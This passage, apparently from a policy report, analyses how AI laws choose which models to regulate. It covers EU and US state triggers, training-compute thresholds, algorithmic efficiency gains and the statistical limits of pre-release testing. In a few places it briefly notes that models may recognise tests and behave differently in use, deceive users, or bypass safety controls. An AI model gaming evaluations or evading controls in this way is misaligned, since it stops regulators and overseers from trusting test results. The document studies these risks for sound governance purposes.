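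In a separate paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for triggers of this kind because rules tied to a model's traits quickly go out of date. It adds that American regulators of finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly, already regulate the firm instead. With a spending trigger, however, a small company could release a dangerous model and escape the law.

A draft under negotiation in the Senate goes further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of talks among John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company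 could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

The duty of care, as Stan describes it, would concern a developer's aims more than its results, despite its name. The power to block a release would matter more, because a finding about the model itself would decide whether it could be released. A company with an excellent framework could therefore still have to withhold a model.

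Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October, also without legislative text. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set safety standards for frontier models. Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. Systems that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that may bypass safety controls, would face closer review. Penalties remain undecided. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Cantwell may chair the committee from January.

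Federal testing before release is voluntary for now. CSIS reports that the White House considered a mandatory review after Anthropic's Mythos model showed it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. One official spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June 2026 only set up a way for willing companies to give the government early access to their models.

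| Law or proposal | Trigger | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU prohibited practices | A listed practice, judged by its purpose or effects | Do not release or use the system | What the system does and, for the new bans, the strength of its safeguards |
| EU high-risk systems | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Manage risk, data, oversight and accuracy | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment, often by the provider |
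| EU general-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes from training compute | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Model evaluations and documentation |
| California SB 53 | Training compute and, for most duties, revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework | Published reports, with outside evaluation optional |
| New York RAISE Act | Size of model and developer | Much as in California | Published documents, with outside evaluation optional |
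| Illinois SB 315 | Size of model and developer | Much as in California | Annual independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Spending on AI research and development | Manage and disclose catastrophic risk | Independent audits |
| Senate draft (no text) | Most advanced capabilities | Design to prevent catastrophic risks | Safety tests by a body not yet agreed, with power to block release |
| Cantwell framework (no text) | Frontier models, with closer review of dangerous capabilities | Meet NIST standards | Continuous testing and independent audits |

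### A model with no single use

Classification by intended use suits a product that does one job. A company that sells software for screening CVs knows that its product falls under employment, one of the listed areas, and can test it on CVs. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. Its developer could honestly describe it as an assistant for text and code, and customers could then use it to mark exams, assess loan applications or sort asylum claims.

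The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models address only part of this problem. Their heavier duties cover systemic risks, which could spread widely and seriously harm society. An unfair rejection of one job applicant falls under the high-risk rules, which apply only when somebody puts the model to a high-risk use.

When a law applies because of how an AI system is used, the party it makes responsible is often poorly placed to carry out the duties. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers know their models' limitations but not how the models will eventually be used. The firms that adapt a model work closer to the harm but often have less technical skill. The final users understand their own business but may not know about faults that others found earlier, and commercial confidentiality can prevent that information from reaching them. Such laws therefore tend to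 assign the duty to whoever knows the use, while the developer holds much of the knowledge needed to perform it.

### Systems that change category

Under the AI Act, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose replaces the original provider as the provider of that particular system. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants becomes its provider. This seems fair because the employer made the decision that created the risk, but the employer must now document a system whose core it did not build.

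The Act has always required the original provider to cooperate with the new one, and the Omnibus specified what that involves. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But a provider that has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one owes none of this, and a cautious legal department could put that condition into every contract. Firms that build on a general-purpose model would still receive the basic documentation that the Act requires from the model's provider, but that may be much less than they need to test a hiring tool.

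Another gap is that the new high-risk duties don't cover a system lawfully on the market before they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The provider can also keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the duties. The prohibitions still apply to these older systems, and those for public authorities must meet the high-risk duties by August 2030. For the rest, a change in risk doesn't trigger the duties. If a lender discovered in 2029 that an old credit-scoring system treats some applicants much worse than its tests had suggested, the discovery alone would not bring the system under the high-risk duties, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

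### Capabilities and risks found late

A trigger based on capability avoids the problem of declared purpose, but it requires someone to know what the model can do. Testers may miss an ability that users later bring out with better prompts or tools. Reed and colleagues also point out that a danger can arise from the way several companies' technologies interact, rather than from any single component, and so stay hidden until a business uses the combined system.

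The laws allow for some late discoveries. The European Commission can designate a model after release, and SB 53 requires developers to revise their frameworks. But California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable" risks. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen a capability, the developer had no statutory catastrophic risk to assess from it at release, and its duties apply to that capability only once it is known. That may be too late for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

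Another problem with the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is that it compares a model with the most advanced ones. As those improve, an older model could fall behind while remaining just as able to help someone build a weapon, so its relative capability is an imperfect measure of its danger. The Commission has some room to correct for this because it can designate individual models.

### When rules for downstream firms lower safety

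One possible response to these gaps is to regulate each use of a general-purpose model, where the harm occurs, and not the model itself. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how that could make products less safe.

The model has a generalist, which builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular market. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms agree how to share the revenue, the generalist builds the system to some safety level, and the specialist may then raise it. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. The generalist's profit is δrβ₁ − c₀β₀² and the specialist's is (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)². Here β₀ is the safety the generalist provides, β₁ is the safety of the final product, r is the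 revenue per unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, so each further unit costs more than the last.

Here is an example, with made-up numbers, of how the rule backfires. Suppose revenue is 4 per unit of safety, split equally, and both cost terms equal 1. With no regulation, the generalist builds safety up to 1, the specialist adds another 1, and the product reaches 2. Each firm earns 3. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6. The generalist can contribute nothing, because the specialist has to reach 1.6 regardless and still makes a small profit by doing so. The generalist's profit rises to 3.2, the specialist's falls to 0.64, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

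A rule aimed at the specialist alone has this effect only when its minimum is high enough for the generalist to rely on but lower than the safety level the two firms would have achieved without it. In the example, that range is between 1.5 and 2. A minimum below 1.5 changes nothing, because the generalist would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting its own effort. A minimum above 2 raises safety, but the generalist still shifts most of the cost onto the specialist. Laufer and colleagues find that the effect occurs widely, provided that without regulation the generalist would invest something in safety and the specialist would make a profit.

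Regulating both firms can remove the problem and leave both better off. If the generalist in the example must reach 1.2 and the final product 2.6, the generalist earns 3.76 and the specialist 3.24, both more than before. Each firm gains when the other invests in safety, but neither can count on the other to do so unless the two minimums commit them both. In a version of the model that also includes performance, Laufer and colleagues find that well-placed rules for both firms can improve safety and performance together.

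The result depends on the strong assumptions that the regulator can measure safety and strictly enforce the minimum, and that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out. The last assumption is doubtful for the most capable models. A small medical software company may be able to filter a model's answers but can hardly retrain it not to deceive its users. If closing the gap were too expensive, the specialist would withdraw and the generalist would earn nothing, which limits how far the generalist could cut safety. A real generalist also sells to many firms and to the public, so it has other reasons to care about safety. The numerical results come from simulated games and don't measure how often the effect occurs in practice.

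American state laws avoid this trap because they regulate developers, although in the same model, rules for the generalist alone can achieve less safety than rules for both. The AI Act will cover both ends of the chain once its high-risk duties apply in December 2027. However, an exception lets the original provider refuse to cooperate, which brings the Act closer to the harmful case, at least for models too small to carry the systemic-risk duties. A company that turned such a model into a hiring tool would face the full high-risk requirements, while the developer could leave that company to find and fix the model's faults.

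## Is training compute a good test of which models to regulate?

Lawmakers who want duties to apply before a model's release must choose which models to cover while nobody knows what those models will be able to do. Training compute partly solves this problem, because a developer has to plan and pay for a large training run in advance and so knows roughly how many operations it will take. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute is a single number that costs very little to calculate, and that the company renting out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also rises with the developer's budget, so a compute threshold leaves out most start-ups and university laboratories.

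These conveniences would matter little if compute were unrelated to danger. The connection comes from scaling laws, which researchers found by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. As compute rises, a model's error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve, and models with lower error tend to do better at other tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is only approximate.

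Compute is harder to game than a test score, though. European carmakers could improve a car's fuel rating without much improving its actual fuel economy. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, which is roughly what a regulator would want. If a benchmark score triggered regulation, the developer might find a way to lower the score while keeping the capability.

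### The thresholds in 2026

The EU threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The European Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and the Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. MLex reported in August 2025 that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. In April 2026, it reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (Bertuzzi, 2026).

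The American state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a university that trained a model above 10²⁶ would have only the lighter duties.

A draft federal bill written by the AI developer Anthropic would set a lower American threshold, treating models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that this would burden small firms. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times the proposed threshold. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports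 that Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, but the promise followed complaints from safety advocates that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

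For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one, so the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but would fall outside California's SB 53. By Heim and Koessler's figures, an Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Ten thousand of them would need about 19 weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, the run would cost about $25 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments.

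The formula is approximate, but that matters only for models close to a threshold. Deciding which operations to count is harder. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the Carnegie Endowment paper that argues for regulating firms, raises the question of whether a developer should include a run that failed and restarted, or the compute it spent generating artificial training data. It also raises the problem of a model that keeps learning after release, since its training would never end. Two states could resolve these questions differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered.

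Under a recital to the AI Act, the compute total includes everything done before release to enhance the model, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run, because scaling laws describe that run and because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute. Their advice is less sound now. Ball and Ramakrishnan relay industry estimates that by mid-2025 everything after pre-training took 10 to 20 percent of total compute, and many observers expected the share to rise.

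### Better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, in three years. A new model could then match one that is at the American threshold today while falling well below the European threshold.

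Threefold is close to an older estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster fall with more recent models. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that a model's position on the scale depends on its compute like this:

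capability = k × log(compute) + b

The number k measures how much capability improves with extra compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 by comparing small and large models within three Meta model families, each of which used one recipe throughout. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the compute needed the year before, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

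| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Compute for today's 10²⁶ capability after three years | Time until it needs only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 28 months |
| 3-fold | Round number | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |

Sixfold is probably the best single estimate, but it is a weak one. The three Meta families, with four models each, gave rates of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, collects estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold, from a 2024 study.

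A constant rate may also be the wrong model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. A decade of progress has been estimated at 22,000-fold for large models, but it could be as little as 20-fold for a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Most of the gain at large scale came from replacing older networks with the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models. If that pattern holds, new methods help developers with a lot of compute more than they help small ones, and capabilities may take longer to reach small developers than the table implies.

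Still, if leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, then at the sixfold rate a developer could match them with less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2029. At threefold a year, that would happen in early 2031.

The compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, while each year developers can train a more dangerous model without reaching it. Raising the threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but would exempt models as capable as those that first worried lawmakers. Lowering it would cover more of the dangerous models but add to the workload. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move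 the threshold in either direction. The case for lowering it seems stronger unless society's defences improve, because a model stays dangerous after better ones overtake it.

A threshold in dollars has the same problem. During the debate on California's SB 1047, legislators added a condition that a covered model's training compute must also cost at least $100 million, so that the bill would not cover small firms as chips became cheaper. But computing power per dollar doubles roughly every two years, so the amount of compute a developer can use while staying below the limit doubles too, and better algorithms make that compute more productive.

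### Capability that the count leaves out

Training compute does not include run-time compute, which a model uses while working on a request. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, o1-mini at its high setting scores 2.16. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model when it came out five months later, scores 2.09. The benchmarks behind the scale lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which favours o1-mini, but those skills also matter for writing attack software.

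By this formula, o1-mini was probably far below the American threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft research paper that gives it about 100 billion parameters, though that figure may be wrong. Pre-training a model of that size would take about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times as many as in the example above. Reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 17 trillion, so that threshold might have covered o1-mini.

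Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra run-time compute could make a model below a training-compute threshold as capable as models above it. A model of GPT-4's generation might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in run-time compute, because such models stop improving after a point, and raising that point takes skilled engineers. But newer reasoning models kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Counting run-time compute towards the threshold would be awkward, because whether a model exceeded it would depend on how much reasoning each customer paid for.

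The cost of running models also limits who can do this, but that cost is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, for open-weight models, which anyone can download, better algorithms cut the price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions about 3.2-fold each year, and better hardware cuts it a further 1.3-fold. Together they bring the price down to about a quarter of the previous year's. The estimate rests on few models and a short period, and the plausible range for the algorithmic part is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. Even at the low end, someone who downloads a model that was below the threshold at release can afford to get noticeably more out of it a year later.

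Further training adds capability out of proportion to its compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training could then perform like one with 2.5 × 10²⁵ or more, with little increase in its official count. Another company may do this further training. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, under the Commission's guidelines a company that modifies a model is generally presumed to have made a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model above, that means 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Typical fine-tuning, at 1 percent of the original compute, would use about a thirtieth of that.

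A developer can also copy capability by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher". The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the student could be nearly as capable as its teacher and still take less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The AI Act's recital would add the compute used to generate the teacher's answers to the student's total, but it does not mention the far larger amount used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation, so the compute needed for a given capability may fall faster than sixfold a year for a developer with a strong teacher.

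Giving a model tools or having it work with other models doesn't add to its training compute either. A model that can run code, search the web or direct a hundred copies of itself can do things it could not do in a single answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a system of many small models working in parallel is less dangerous than one large model just because each small one took less compute to train, and there is no good reason to assume it is.

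### A filter or a measure?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes from problems like these that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of Hooker's arguments is that small models often outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and another model with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

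These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws count operations. BLOOM's developers trained it on only about 366 billion tokens, or roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or 7 × 10²³ FLOP, so the smaller model used more training compute. Falcon supports Hooker's argument better. Its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is five times as much compute as Llama-3 8B used, but Falcon performed worse.

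Hooker also objects that nobody has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that in 2024 the American threshold, then part of an executive order, covered no model in use. The second objection is out of date, because the leading models have since passed both thresholds. The first still holds, and Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise know of no finding that models above 10²⁶ are particularly likely to be able to cause a catastrophe.

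Heim and Koessler reply that the threshold should be an "initial filter", whereas Hooker treats it as a measure of risk. Developers whose models exceed it should have to notify the regulator and test those models, and the test results should determine which safeguards each model needs. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it studies the ecological risk, and the EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also accepts that training compute is an imperfect measure, but defends it as an easy way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

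The reply works much better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous models below it. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on an assessment that finds nothing. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, it isn't assessed, so the mistake goes uncorrected. The reply therefore depends on having another way to reach models below the threshold. The EU has one, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, but SB 53 does not.

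Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentile of new models, and would combine compute with several measures of performance in a risk index. The percentile would cover the same share of models in a year when all of them were harmless as in a year when most were dangerous, so it would do more to limit the number of models regulators must handle than to improve safety. The index is more promising, although it would require the tests that the compute threshold was meant to let regulators postpone.

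### Triggers based on capability or on the developer

Two models, one real and one hypothetical, show how the alternatives differ. OpenAI's o3-mini is a small model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. The hypothetical model is a general chatbot whose developer used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train it on poor data with outdated methods, and it can do only what free models could already do years ago.

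| Trigger | o3-mini | The large, harmless chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP alone | Probably not covered | Covered |
| 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Probably not covered | Full duties only if the developer is large |
| Dangerous capability | Covered, if someone tests for it | Not covered, once someone has tested it |
| $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Covered, because OpenAI made it | Covered only if the developer spends that much |

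A capability trigger gives the right answer for both models, but only after testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that dangerous capabilities tend to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which capabilities should count. They also argue that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. An outside tester would remove most of that incentive, but the law would then need a rule for which models the tester must examine, and it would be hard to write that rule without a compute threshold. The trigger would also be only as reliable as the tests, and a model that recognises the tests may defeat them.

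Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate firms rather than models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year, or plans to in the current one. This avoids arguments about which operations to count and when a modified model becomes a new one. It also covers risks that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a powerful training method, and risky use of a model inside the company. A firm might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and few companies could plausibly claim to be at the frontier.

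But if a start-up with a $50 million budget distilled a model as capable as o3-mini, a spending trigger would miss it, as would a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous capabilities could spread far beyond the leading firms, and say they have no very good answer beyond investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They would still want the leading firms covered, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first.

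They also describe a hybrid that deserves more attention than they give it. The law could cover every activity of any developer that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI would then have duties for o3-mini because of the company's larger models, and the regulator would need to establish the training compute of only one model per company. If the regulator could also designate models by capability, as the Commission can, it would have some way to cover the start-up, though perhaps only after release.

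The points above concern compute as a trigger for regulation, where mistakes are at least partly correctable, but some proposals could make compute part of the duty itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft of the SAFE AI Act, published in early December 2026, that would let a federal body require companies to set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious input to limit. The defence of compute as a first filter would not apply to such a limit, because no later test would correct it if it were badly chosen. Better algorithms would also steadily weaken the limit, since a company could train a more capable model each year without exceeding it. *The Closing Window* warns that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically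 dangerous model.

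## How much safety can testing before release demonstrate?

A compute threshold only picks out models for closer examination. The regulator still has to decide whether each one is safe enough to release. Under a performance requirement, the regulator can simply set a maximum failure rate and have someone test the model against it. But a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in use. Even if it doesn't, testers can only rule out failures common enough to turn up during the test.

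### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one trial has no effect on the next. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at luck with a 5 percent chance, so the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run is the one for which

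(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Possible failures at a million uses a day |
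|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15 in 10,000 | 1,500 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 1,000 days |

Ten thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with as many as 300 failures a day in a service with a million daily uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. The first row is the size of the question bank in China's standard, which accepts a 90 percent score. Even a perfect score would be consistent with as many as 1,500 bad answers a day.

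How much this matters depends on the failure. A company could probably tolerate 300 rude answers a day, but not 300 payments to the wrong account, and even one answer that helps somebody build a weapon may be too many. Testing is therefore better at demonstrating safety from frequent, mild harms than from the catastrophes that the American state laws address.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit for a safety-critical function is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous running. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a whole ten-hour flight. A single copy of such a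 system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking how confident an observer should become. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will last another t hours is

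t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must have more or less believed in those odds before the test. The aviation target is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying.

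Engineers have tried to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, removing six bugs had cut the failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. At that pace the program would meet the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. This is a worse problem for AI, because retraining a model to correct one behaviour can change others, which makes earlier successful trials weaker evidence about the new version.

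A developer's good record provides only a little evidence that its next product will be safe enough. If all n of its previous products were safe enough and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will also be safe enough at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten such products, there would still be a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh is not safe enough.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers in how quickly they can test. Butler and Finelli found that testing can demonstrate extreme reliability if a system receives inputs rarely in use but testers can run them quickly. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 1.3 years of testing. A chatbot is closer to this case than a flight computer is, since its developer can run thousands of copies in parallel. But somebody must judge all the answers,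 and if an automatic grader misses half of the bad ones, a clean run rules out only rates above 6/n. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini said that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible and shifted the doubt to the test set-up and the judging of results. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

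Aviation regulators mainly accept evidence that the manufacturer followed DO-178, a standard for developing and checking software with a complete record of each step, rather than relying on testing to show that the software meets the target. Littlewood and Strigini complained that this replaces an impossible method with an insufficient one. It may still have worked well. Levy and Perl say that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified this way, though their source dates from 2011. The best-known numerical safety target specifies an outcome, but regulators accept evidence about process to show that it has been met, so it is a weaker precedent for AI performance requirements than it looks.

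### Levy and Perl's certificate

Levy and Perl want AI regulators to set numerical limits, and they propose a statistical test for enforcing them. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must meet it. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which engineers can't settle by calculation because it depends on how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for getting around quickly.

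The developer or an outside body would then run the test. Levy and Perl's example is a car's emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians:

1. Draw a random set of pedestrian images that the system classifies correctly.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of each image, with glare, lens scratches or sensor noise.
3. Run the copies and record the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer.
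4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and rescale them if they don't.
5. Calculate from the curve how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.
6. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the final figure is no higher than δ. The tester needs only the confidence scores from the system, and anyone can repeat the test against the same published limits.

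The test can claim failure rates far below 3/n because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 altered images, and the failure point is six standard deviations above the average score. On a perfect bell curve, the probability of a score that high is about one in a billion, so a thousand images would appear to establish what otherwise takes three billion. But hardly any of the thousand scores will lie more than three standard deviations out, so the check in step 4 can't confirm the curve's shape at six. If the true curve is only slightly thicker at the end, failures could be thousands of times more common than the certified rate. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1 percent of exact calculations on small networks of about 300 neurons. That is good evidence that the method works for failure rates large enough to count, but not for rates of one in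 a billion.

The margin in step 6 creates the opposite problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use it to calculate the sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion with 99 percent confidence, that is

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

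The braking example has other gaps. The test leaves out pedestrians whom the system misses in ordinary conditions, because it starts from images that the system classifies correctly. It also compares a failure rate per image with a limit per hour, and the two can differ greatly. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system that takes ten inputs a second and must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight can fail on only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. Levy and Perl present the braking example as a proof of concept and say that full validation would need a real deployed system.

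They also acknowledge a certificate's limits. It would be valid only if disturbances are random, like glare, rather than caused by an attacker, and only while conditions stay within the agreed range. Random sampling could also miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, in which case the test would certify an unsafe system.

Language models fit the scheme badly. When researchers changed single characters in sentences to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the bell-curve check even after rescaling. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the range of conditions until the check succeeds, for instance by replacing words with synonyms instead of introducing typing errors. The resulting certificate would be valid, but it would not cover the typing errors users would still make.

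Agents would be harder still, because an agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which changes the situation it faces next, while a braking system only chooses between fixed categories. It is unclear what a "slightly altered" version of a week's work would be. Small failure rates also add up over many steps, so an agent that goes wrong once in 10,000 steps will go wrong in about 2 percent of 200-step tasks.

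The first half of the proposal doesn't depend on the second. A regulator could set a limit of one failure in 10,000 for some moderate harm and require 30,000 trials, drawn at random from realistic use, with no failures. This would not require assuming a bell curve, and a well-funded developer could carry out the trials.

### Why real use is harder

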